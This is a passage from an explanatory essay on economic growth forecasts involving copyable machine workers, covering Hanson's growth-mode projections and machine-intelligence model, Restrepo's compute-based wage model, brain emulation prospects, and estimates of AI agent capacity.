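The method can be used to project more than one future mode, and Roodman points out that an endless series of them would end in a singularity. If every mode lasted for eight doublings and grew 158 times as fast as the one before, a next mode with a doubling time of 2.1 weeks would be over in about 17 weeks. The one after it would take 18 hours, and the one after that about seven minutes. All the modes after the 17-week one would together take less than a day.

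Hanson thought an infinite series of modes quite unreasonable and expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. Even a "slow" mode that doubled every two years would go through twenty doublings in forty years, more than any earlier mode. The fixed distribution must therefore fail at some point, but we cannot tell from past speedups whether it will fail before the next transition, after it, or after several more.

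### Slower growth since the 1960s

Some critics think the projection has already failed. World growth has fallen from around 6% a year in the mid-1960s to about half that now, even though output has doubled three times since. They argue that, apart from brief fluctuations, growth had previously always been faster after three doublings, so the fastest growth may be in the past. Magnus Vinding, in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, estimated the growth rate at each doubling of world output. For the latest doubling, in 2021, he used the average for 2015 to 2022, which was 2.65%.

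The slowdown is real, but it may not be unprecedented. In Kremer's figures, world population doubled about three times between 1000 BC and AD 1500, but unevenly. It grew by 0.14% a year in the first eight centuries and shrank slightly between 1200 and 1400. These figures are rough, and any claim that nothing similar had happened before is also uncertain. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and says nobody can be sure whether this time is different.

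The cause of the slowdown also matters. A commenter on Vinding's post attributed much of it to slower population growth, while accepting that income per person has also grown more slowly in the richest countries. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* likewise attributes the end of the acceleration to the fall in birth rates, which it dates to about 1880. The slowdown is weak evidence about an economy that could manufacture workers if the main cause is a shortage of new people, but much stronger evidence if ideas or resources are running out.

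### The record so far

Three of Hanson's sample dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed without a transition when he published them. The next is 2032, so there has been little chance to test the dates. He also reported an earlier and more specific forecast by the technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that a desktop computer would match the raw computing ability of a human brain in roughly the mid-2020s, after which computers could replace most human labour. Hanson added that formal models, including his own, suggested the economy might then double in "a year or so, or even much less".

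A doubling time of one year means growth of 100% a year, and two years means 41%. World growth has not come close to either rate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast growth of 3.0% for 2026, and ABC News reported that the October outlook raised this only to 3.1%. The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, so AI is already affecting growth, but on an ordinary scale. The projection of a new growth mode was conditional on machines replacing most labour, which has not happened. The lack of a sharp rise in growth is therefore stronger evidence against the projected date than against the link between machine workers and growth.

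Hanson's CES fit also implies a growth rate for the present, which is easier to check. That rate is about 5.5% a year for 2020, the midpoint of the industrial transition, and slightly higher since then.

| Year | CES fit | Sum of exponentials | IMF | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 2026 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% (forecast) | 2.6% (forecast) |

The World Bank figures come from NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* and Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*. They are lower than the IMF's mainly because the World Bank weights countries at market exchange rates, while the IMF weights them by purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. Maddison's data also use purchasing power, so the IMF figures are the fairer comparison. Adding De Long's 0.7 points for new goods would raise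 the IMF's 2026 figure to 3.8%, almost two points below the CES fit. The pandemic and the Iran war explain some weak years, but growth had already fallen short of the fit before 2020, and Freight News reports that the 2020s are on track to be the weakest decade since the 1960s.

In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, Christiano makes the same criticism, that Hanson's fit implies growth accelerating to 12% a year (a doubling time of 6.3 years). The post's author replies that the fit treats the spread of industry from country to country as one slow worldwide transition. This treatment would explain the late date of 2020, but it suggests that no country's industrial economy ever has to reach the 6.3-year doubling time.

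This weakens the two-week forecast, which starts from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. If the true figure is the present doubling time of about 22 years, the industrial economy grew only about 40 times as fast as the farming economy. That changes both the forecast's starting point and one of the three past speedups, so the same method gives a next doubling time of between five weeks and about six and a half months.

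## A growth model in which machines can replace workers

Past growth modes suggest how fast the next one might be, but not what would cause it. Hanson (2001) modeled one possible cause in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. If computers can do human jobs, investors can expand the workforce as quickly as they like, at a cost that falls with the price of computers. With parameter values he considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. That is explosive growth by the usual definition, but the tenfold speedup is much smaller than any in his CES fit.

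Hanson announced the first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), in September 1998. Three months earlier, Hanson had published doubts that a single invention could make a large difference to growth, because it would have to raise the return on almost every kind of investment. Even free electricity would make little difference at first, since consumers pay mostly for its transport. Machine workers come closer to meeting this condition because almost everything takes labour to produce. This is also an answer to Finney's question about why emulations would differ from other computer technologies.

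### When investors start building machine workers

The model has one production function:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ, with L = H + U

Here M is ordinary computers, which help people work, and K is all other capital. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Labour's 0.25 is well below the roughly two-thirds of income that goes to wages in rich countries because he counts education and training as capital. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by 71%. One can read the missing 0.23 as the share of inputs in fixed supply, such as land.

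Someone who buys a computer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. To be worth buying, it must earn (I + d)·P a year, where P is its price, I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price falls. If prices halve every two years, d is 34.7%. With interest at 5%, a computer has to earn about 40% of its price each year. Ignoring running costs, a machine that could replace a worker paid $40,000 a year would be worth buying once its price fell to about $100,000.

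Before that point U is zero, computers only complement people, and wages rise with output per person. With Hanson's values, wages grow by 2.8% a year while the price of computers falls by 34.7%, so the gap closes at 37.5% a year. A machine worker that costs a thousand times too much becomes competitive in about 18 years. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the price need not fall at all, because if a machine can do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable.

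### From 4.3% to 45%

In steady growth, ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Spending on computers also grows at g, but each computer costs less every year, so their number grows at g + d. Before the switch, labour grows only with the human population, at a rate n. If technology improves at a rate τ, the contributions add up to

g = τ + α·n + β·g + γ·(g + d)

After the switch, investors add machine workers until these earn no more than other computers do. Labour then also grows at g + d:

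g = τ + β·g + (α + γ)·(g + d)

Solving each equation for g gives

before: g = (τ + α·n + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (τ + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human population | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38 | 0 |
| Cheaper computers | 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.69 | 0.27 × 34.7 = 9.36 |
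| Sum | 2.07 | 10.36 |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

(The 45% is a continuous rate and compounds to 57% over a year.)

The sum rises fivefold because falling computer prices now cut the cost of inputs whose combined exponent is 0.27 instead of 0.02. The divisor also falls by about half because labour is now one of the inputs that grow with output, which roughly doubles growth further.

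Without falling computer prices, the same formulas give growth of 2.9% before the switch and 4.3% after it. In this model, the ability to manufacture workers alone raises the growth rate by about half, less than the doubling or quadrupling that Hanson suggested in IEEE Spectrum. Nearly all the model's acceleration comes from the assumption that the new workers keep getting cheaper at the pace of computer hardware.

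The result also depends heavily on the 0.23 left for fixed inputs. Hanson tries raising all three exponents by 20%, which leaves less than 0.08, and adjusts technology to keep growth before the switch the same. After the switch, output then doubles in under six months. The base case may well exaggerate how much fixed inputs slow growth, since Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. In their version of the model, a 5% share for land makes steady growth 20 times the rate of technological progress, even if machines never get cheaper. Technological progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20%.

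### Jobs kept for people, learning by doing and gradual automation

People may want some services only from other people, perhaps for status. If these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 and machines take over the other 0.20, output after the switch grows 31% a year and doubles every 27 months. Growth is therefore about a third slower when humans keep a fifth of labour's role than when machines take over all of it.

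Another variant makes technology depend on experience. Technology improves as output accumulates, and computers get cheaper as people use more of them. Hanson set the strength of both effects to match today's economy, with 1% technological progress and computer prices halving every two years. Growth before the switch is still about 4.3%, but a tiny amount of automation changes the growth rate enormously.

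| Human labour's exponent | Doubling time, fixed rates of progress | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 14 years | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

With learning by doing, steady growth is the contribution of human population growth divided by a number that measures how far the economy is from feeding its own growth without limit. That number is 0.088 at the start, about 0.006 when human labour's exponent is 0.241, and negative at 0.24. (The rounded values in the paper give nearly 15 months in the middle row, not 13.)

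So machines need to take over only 4% of human labour's role to end steady growth. This result shouldn't be read as a forecast. In this variant, experience accounts for the whole fall in computer prices, which requires each doubling of cumulative computer use to cut the price by 46%. That puts the economy very close to runaway growth before any machine replaces a worker. Hanson used the variant to show how dramatic such models can be, but his main results use fixed rates of progress.

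In the basic model, machines can suddenly do every job. A more realistic version has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. An IEEE Spectrum article illustrates this with a landscape in which the sea covers the tasks that machines do more cheaply. As machines improve, the water rises. On a steep slope the shore moves inland slowly, but on a plateau a small rise floods a large area. Hanson expected a plateau if the machines were brain emulations, because their relative abilities across jobs would be much like ours.

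In the marginal job, a person's wage must equal the cost of the machines that would do the same work. Suppose machines go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75%, and people are three times better, relative to machines, at the 75th-percentile job than at the 25th. The share of jobs left to people falls by two-thirds and their advantage in the marginal job triples, so output per person must rise ninefold relative to the price of computers for this much automation to pay. If output per person grows by 22% a year and computer prices halve every two years, this takes a little under four years.

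The 22% matters less than the slope. At 2% growth per person, the same change would take six years, because most of it comes from computers getting cheaper. If people were also a hundred times better at the 75th-percentile job, instead of three times, it would take almost 16 years. Hanson gives no evidence for the factor of three, which suits emulations better than AI systems that are superb at some tasks and poor at others.

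A third model separates hardware from software and physical capital from education. The growth equation keeps almost the same form, so the main results do not depend on combining the items in each pair.

### Why wages rise and then fall

With a range of jobs, the human wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. Automation raises output per person and lowers that share. When machines go from 1% of jobs to 2%, the human share shrinks by only about 1%, so even a modest gain in output per person raises wages. When they go from 98% to 99%, the human share halves, so output per person would have to double to keep wages from falling. In the four-year example, output per person rises about 2.4-fold and the human share falls threefold, so wages end up about a fifth lower.

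Once machines can do every job, nobody has to pay a person more than a machine would cost. Wages then fall with computer prices, halving every two years, so after a decade they are a thirty-second of what they were. A one-time jump in interest rates would make machines more expensive to finance and might offset a couple of years of this decline. If machines cost less to run than people need to live on, wages can fall below human subsistence. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year and output by only 45%, so output per worker falls. This is a Malthusian economy in which the population can double in ten months.

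Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found the same rise and fall in a model where tasks complement one another more strongly. They describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose one unit of capital can do one worker's job in any automated task. If machines can do 90% of tasks, people remain scarce only while there are at least nine units of capital per worker. If machines can do 99%, the threshold rises to 99 units. When automation outpaces capital accumulation, some people have to compete directly with machines, and wages collapse even though other tasks still need humans. In one simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation but later recover, because capital catches up and a long tail of difficult tasks remains. In the simulations where machines can do every task within five or twenty years, wages do not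 recover.

Trammell and Korinek show that if all inputs can expand together, full automation need not lower wages, and it raises them if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people. Wages do worse when some inputs are fixed, as they did for farmers in the Malthusian story. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that as machine workers multiply, land and slow-to-build capital such as railways could hold wages down in the same way. Barnett expects faster innovation to support wages for a while, but gives a one-in-three chance that they fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century.

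Barnett accepts that there would be gains from trade between people and machines but observes that nothing guarantees those gains would cover the cost of food. Barnett is responding to the common argument that both sides would gain from trade because people would still have a comparative advantage in something.

Jobs that only people can do would change the result. In the variant where such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, human labour's share of output falls by four-fifths at the switch, but wages then grow with output per person. Growing at about 30% a year, they would return to their old level in five and a half years.

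Even as wages fall, people's income per head rises by more than 40% a year if, as a group, they keep a constant share of all capital, including machine workers. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that even a small part of this wealth would let people live comfortably. That is true for anyone who owns such a part, but a household that lives on wages and owns nothing would depend on transfers or charity, which the model does not include.

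### Instant capital and ever-cheaper computers

Hanson assumes that all capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, and that it never wears out. Neither assumption directly affects the steady growth rate. A constant rate of wear or a constant building delay would raise the return that investors require, but that return would still be constant over time, so the formulas would give the same answer. Wear and delays would change when machine workers become profitable and how much capital the economy holds.

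The size of the capital stock is a more serious difficulty. Suppose people discount the future by 3% a year and value each percentage gain in consumption equally, as in Hanson's June 1998 paper. Growth of 45% then requires an interest rate of about 47%, and capital other than computers is worth only 1.1 years of output, compared with 8.6 years before the switch. Each unit of capital has to yield eight times as much output, and people have to invest about three-quarters of output, up from 39%. A Cobb-Douglas function allows the higher yield because adding workers to a machine always increases its output. Real factories may not allow it, and the formula leaves out another limit, the time factories need to produce more factories.

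The fixed rate at which computer prices fall affects the growth rate most. The table changes only the price trend after the switch and keeps Hanson's other values.

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Growth after the switch | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 8% a year (microprocessors, 2008–2013) | 13% | 5 years |
| Doubling every two years (Hanson) | 45% | 18 months |
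| 49% a year (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 51% | 16 months |

The microprocessor figure comes from *Discussion*, a commentary by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) on a later growth model. They report that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, by 29% a year from 2004 to 2008 and by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The AI-chip figure comes from Epoch AI, which found almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of chips took over. Hanson's rate is therefore close to the recent average for AI chips, but the trend is far from steady, and Thompson and colleagues expect these chips to run into the same physical limits as ordinary processors.

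Better software could make up for slower progress in hardware. According to Thompson and colleagues, better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. These figures cover the cost of training a model, not of running it as a worker, but both costs affect the price of a machine worker. Hanson called the fixed rate conservative partly because he expected faster growth to speed up innovation in computing.

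### Restrepo's model, in which computing power sets wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power (compute). The model does not need particular exponents. It separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows, such as crafts or hospitality. If people alone did a bottleneck task, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth using compute for it. So machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people.

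If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A·(Q + C)

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. People and machines no longer multiply each other's output. A worker adds only as much as the compute that would replace them, and earns that amount. If this compute could produce $50,000 of output a year elsewhere, the worker earns $50,000, however large the economy becomes. Supplementary work adds a further term to output, but pay for it stays below the same kind of ceiling, because employers would otherwise automate it.

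As Q grows, C becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as compute. In Hanson's model after the switch, the number of computers doubles about every ten months and output every 18 months. In Restrepo's, the same growth in compute would double output every ten months. Output grows more slowly in Hanson's model because some of its inputs are fixed or accumulate more slowly than computers. If compute also does research, Restrepo's economy grows faster still, at the growth rate of compute multiplied by 1 + 1/k, where k measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Even then, the economy's growth rate rises without limit only if the growth rate of compute does.

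Fixed inputs also explain why wages behave differently in the two models. In Hanson's, computers get cheaper relative to output and each one adds less and less to it, so the wage they set keeps falling. In Restrepo's, each unit of compute produces the same output however much compute there is, so wages level off. In both, labour's share of income tends to zero. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, it would exceed the number of people alive after ten more doublings, or a little over eight years. Under Restrepo's formula, workers would then earn less than half of output if replacing a person took one brain's worth of compute.

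Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than in an economy without AI, because workers who would earn more without AI could always set up a zone without it and produce what they did before. The argument requires labour and compute to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, its workers have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of such inputs. Thompson and colleagues add that the comparison is with a world without any automation, so it does not show that workers would gain from more automation than there is today. They also doubt that markets would keep paying workers what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

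The models also differ on whether demand for human company could keep wages rising. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, as with a machine therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. Thompson and colleagues give the counterexample of athletes, whose work would lose its point if machines did it, and Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. A few such jobs are enough to keep some people employed, but wages in general would rise with output only if people kept spending a steady share of their fast-growing income on such work.

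Restrepo finds that the path to full automation depends on which is scarcer, compute or the knowledge of how to automate a task. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If knowledge is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and the pay of the people who did it can drop at once. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two that varies by task. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

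## Brain emulations and AI systems as copyable workers

In the growth models, a machine worker is a unit of labour that gets cheaper every year. Hanson has also described the worker in detail, as software that someone trains once and copies for as long as the copies earn at least what they cost. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what copying would do to wages, and in *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) described an economy of brain emulations that doubles every few weeks. AI systems have reached the labour market before emulations. They are just as easy to copy but cannot yet do everything a person can, which affects how suddenly growth could rise.

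### What copying does to wages

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload, an older word for an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would own nothing at first, but she would have all the lawyer's training and could start work immediately. If contract lawyers earn enough to live on and to repay a loan for the hardware, the copy would probably find life worth living, so the lawyer agrees. The same reasoning applies to every later copy until wages have fallen to the lowest level that some capable upload lawyer will accept. This would happen even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, because the few who agree can fill the market. Many human lawyers then lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers, including uploads, has risen.

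Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage that would result. In symbols, it is

w = h + T/N + p

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, N is the number of trained copies and p is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware and energy cost $10,000 a year, training costs $1 million and each copy works for five years. Ignoring interest and p, a single worker would have to earn $210,000 a year to cover these costs. With a thousand copies the figure is $10,200, and with a million it is 20 cents above the cost of the hardware. Long training would no longer be a reason for high pay.

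The size of p depends on competition. A family of copies that faced no competition in its trade could limit its numbers and charge more, much as software companies charge far more than it costs them to make another copy. In the 2016 book, Hanson estimated that a thousand scanned people, along with about a thousand useful small changes to their minds, would create enough competition to bring almost all wages within a factor of four of the hardware cost. He assumed competitive markets and little regulation. Governments could keep wages higher by restricting copying, but he thought this would take strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance, since otherwise copying would move to countries that allowed it.

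Hanson expects the share of world income paid as wages to rise in such an economy, whereas human labour's share tends to zero in the growth models. The two claims are compatible because ems earn those wages. They spend most of the money on hardware, energy and cooling. People who own those things, or who lent to the ems, grow richer.

### Speed and rest

Hanson expects the cost of running a brain emulation, or em, to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. An em running at a thousand times human speed would finish a year's work in under nine hours, but the job would cost about the same as at human speed. For the same hourly cost, a firm could run a thousand ems at human speed. High speed is therefore most useful for work that one mind has to do in sequence, such as managing a project or writing a large program. Hanson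 argues that higher speed alone should not raise economic growth much.

AI companies already sell speed, though on worse terms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode makes the models write up to 2.5 times as fast but doubles the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI. The same work therefore costs twice as much.

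An em would have human habits and get tired. Hanson's solution is the "spur", a copy of a rested worker made at the start of the working day and ended or retired when the day is over. Spurs would cut labour costs to between a third and a half of what they would otherwise be, but the original would not gain what a spur learned. AI systems do not get tired, so an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) can run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour employee.

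### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on the historical series of growth modes and on the time today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment. He expects faster growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as other capital, though he also expects stronger competition to help. Because so much of this growth would come from adding inputs, innovation would matter less than it does to growth today.

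*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, gives Hanson's baseline as an economy that doubles at least once a month. At one doubling a month, the economy would be about 17 million times as large after two years. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, but an em running at what he considers the typical speed, a thousand times ours, would experience that as one or two thousand years.

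In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are and gives only about 2% of the book to biological humans. Caplan also expected little practical difference between ems and general AI, because employers would choose robot-like people to emulate. Neither point weakens the economic argument, which applies to any capable worker that can be copied cheaply.

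Caplan also thought Hanson's attempts to reassure readers made the future sound worse. In a longer review at Econlib (2016), he quoted Hanson's reminder that near-subsistence wages had been normal for almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Hanson's fuller answer is that an em could be poor without being hungry, ill or in pain. Other critics said nobody can foresee social change on this scale. Hanson replied that past forecasters had done so at least dimly, and that his own method was to apply standard results from physics, economics and other fields one at a time. Each step may be reasonable, but the forecast still depends on every major assumption in the chain.

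In the comments on another Econlib (2016) post about the book, one reader defended monthly doubling by arguing that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, all of which could plausibly double in a month. The reader took for granted the claim that most needs support, that power stations and chip factories could be built that quickly. Another reader joked that ems could triple measured output every day by selling one another poetry. Rapid growth would matter little to anyone outside the em economy unless it included things other than software.

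### Which of three technologies comes last

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the suddenness of the transition depends on which part of emulation is ready last: the brain scans, the models of brain cells or cheap enough computers. If computers are last, the transition is broad and people can see it coming as prices fall. If scanning is last, the transition is narrow, but people can still anticipate it. If the cell models are last, the transition is narrow and takes people by surprise.

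How sudden the transition is depends on how far the other technologies have advanced when the last one arrives. If computers come last, the first emulations are expensive and can take only the best-paid jobs. If cell models come last, computers may already be cheap enough to run many copies of the first emulation that works. Hanson argued in 1994 that a ban on uploading would not stop computers from improving, so delaying the transition would probably make it more sudden. A delay would also favour the first few people uploaded, whose copies might fill nearly every job before anyone else could enter the market.

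Of the three technologies that brain emulation needs, computing now looks least likely to arrive last. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect nervous system, and that large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. For mammal brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than processing power.

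Scanning has become much cheaper but is still very expensive. The first complete wiring map of an animal, the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has cut this to about $100, largely because AI now traces most of the neurons and people only correct its mistakes. Researchers have complete maps of several adult fruit-fly brains and are checking the first maps of zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at $100 each a map would cost $8.6 trillion, or nearly 7% of world product. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammal neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, which makes the AI's mistakes harder to correct. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

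The cell models are the least certain part. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but most maps contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings of living brains could supply some of this information, but no method has captured every electrical spike in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Nobody knows how to reliably tell what a neuron does from its structure alone, or which biological details an emulation could leave out. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring map since 1986, but Zanichelli and colleagues credit today's models only with reproducing specific behaviours.

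Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and a simulation if it just matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. A simulation is more likely than an emulation to fail in situations unlike those it learned from. This can matter even to an employer who doesn't care why a worker gives the right answer, because people are often valuable at work for their ability to handle such situations.

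In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that cell models would take longer than scans or computers. The evidence since then supports that guess, though scanning a human brain is also far from affordable. By Hanson's reasoning, the transition would be most abrupt if cell models came last. The wait for them also leaves a very long time for something else to take over the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly on emulation.

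### The digital workers that exist

Hanson assumed in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when brain emulations (ems) arrived, and that the em economy would double many times before software reached that level. Instead, AI systems already do paid work, while no one has a validated emulation of even a worm.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the most direct measure of this. The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the index's release. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

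That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but the index covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished project, so it does not show that AI could fill 41% of jobs. A client also needs someone able to judge the work to spend time identifying the 59% of projects that fall short. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a test from the same month in which six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real work tasks. None of them met the standard that Epoch would expect of an employee.

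People are nevertheless giving agents longer tasks. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual users sampled by OpenAI had asked its coding agent, Codex, to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. The figure counts these users whether or not the agent succeeded.

An emulation would start with all of one person's abilities, including those that nobody knows how to describe or test. It could learn an office job as a new employee does, mostly by watching and working with colleagues. An AI system may be far better than any person at one part of a job but unreliable at another, so a firm often has to reorganize the work before the system can do much of it. Hanson expected early emulations to threaten programmers sooner than janitors because they would lack good bodies, and AI agents threaten programmers sooner for the same reason.

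AI systems are probably much cheaper to run than ems. For his 1994 calculations, Hanson assumed that one brain would need 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) of fast memory. Nvidia's GB300, a current top AI chip, has 288 gigabytes, so a single em would occupy more than 400 of them. Hanson's figure was only illustrative, but the gap is large. Regardless of that figure, many AI agents can save memory by sharing one copy of a trained model, since only the records of their separate tasks differ. Each em would change as it learned and would gradually need separate memory for everything that had changed.

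### How many agents the chips could run

To cause explosive growth, digital workers would have to be numerous as well as capable. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that companies can double the number of AI chips every year. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while total computing power rose only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently than their raw computing power would suggest. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will double about every five and a half months. In Hanson's growth model, the number of computers doubles only every ten months, even after machines have taken over all human work.

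Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 to 2027. They estimated the number of chips from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable current models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running without a break, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

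The estimates count hours of operation, not hours of human-quality work. An agent may do a person's day of work in minutes, or run for hours without producing anything useful. The estimates also describe what the hardware could do, and Li and Bye say demand may not grow fast enough to use it.

Their revenue figures give a rough idea of what the work costs. If only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this by a fifth of the full-time equivalents gives between $19,000 and $190,000 for the hours one employee works in a year. An hour of work from the best agents is therefore not yet close to free. In Hanson's account, competition would push these prices down towards the cost of hardware and energy. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is already falling 13-fold a year.

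If agent capacity is already growing faster than the number of machine workers in Hanson's model, a shortage of copies cannot explain why the world economy is growing at only about 3%. The simplest explanation is that current agents are not full substitutes for human workers. Growth in Hanson's model also stays ordinary while machines do only some jobs, however many machines there are. A more direct test of the argument will come if agents become able to do nearly all remote work while their capacity is still growing this fast.

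### Whether gradual AI weakens the argument

Hanson's argument for a sudden change relied on ems taking over many tasks at about the same time, because their relative abilities would be like ours. AI systems have been taking over tasks one by one, starting with the ones they do best, which should spread the transition over a longer period.

How much a steep slope lengthens the transition depends on how fast the price of machine work falls. In Hanson's version with a range of jobs, prices halve every two years, and machines take six years to go from doing 25% of job types to 75% on a gentle slope and almost 16 years on a steep one. If prices instead fall 13-fold a year, the transition takes about ten months on the gentle slope and a little over two years on the steep one. The steep slope then adds less than a year and a half, compared with almost ten years in Hanson's original figures.

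There are two reasons to expect it to take longer than that. The calculation assumes that firms replace people as soon as doing so saves money, but in practice they have to reorganize the work. Lower prices also make no difference to tasks that current models cannot do at all. For those tasks, the pace depends on new abilities, which may come steadily or not at all for some years.

Gradual progress is a weaker objection to the claim that growth would eventually be faster. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson said that his forecast did not depend on how quickly machines became intelligent, only on their eventually doing most important mental tasks as well as people. An economy that took twenty years to reach this point would have the same copyable workforce as one that took two, but it would have had more time to adjust, and its growth rate would have risen in stages.

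A late breakthrough could still make the last stage abrupt. Suppose agents become good at most parts of most jobs but for years lack one ability that nearly every job requires, such as noticing their own mistakes. Companies would keep building data centres for the work that agents can already do. Once a new model had the missing ability, its owner could install it on chips already running hundreds of millions of agents, and all of them would gain the ability within days. Hanson made the same argument in 1994 about delayed uploads, except that the missing piece was cell models.

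## How fast machines could reproduce the economy's physical capital

Software can spread across existing chips in days, but output cannot keep doubling unless someone builds more chips, robots, power stations and factories. If machines do all of that work, the speed of growth depends on how long the economy's capital takes to produce an equal amount of new capital. Estimates of this time range from a month to about three years. They differ mainly because some count only the factories that make machines, while others include everything those factories depend on.

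### When output becomes proportional to capital

Hanson argues in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that if factories could make workers as well as machines, doubling both would double output, as long as land and raw materials were plentiful.

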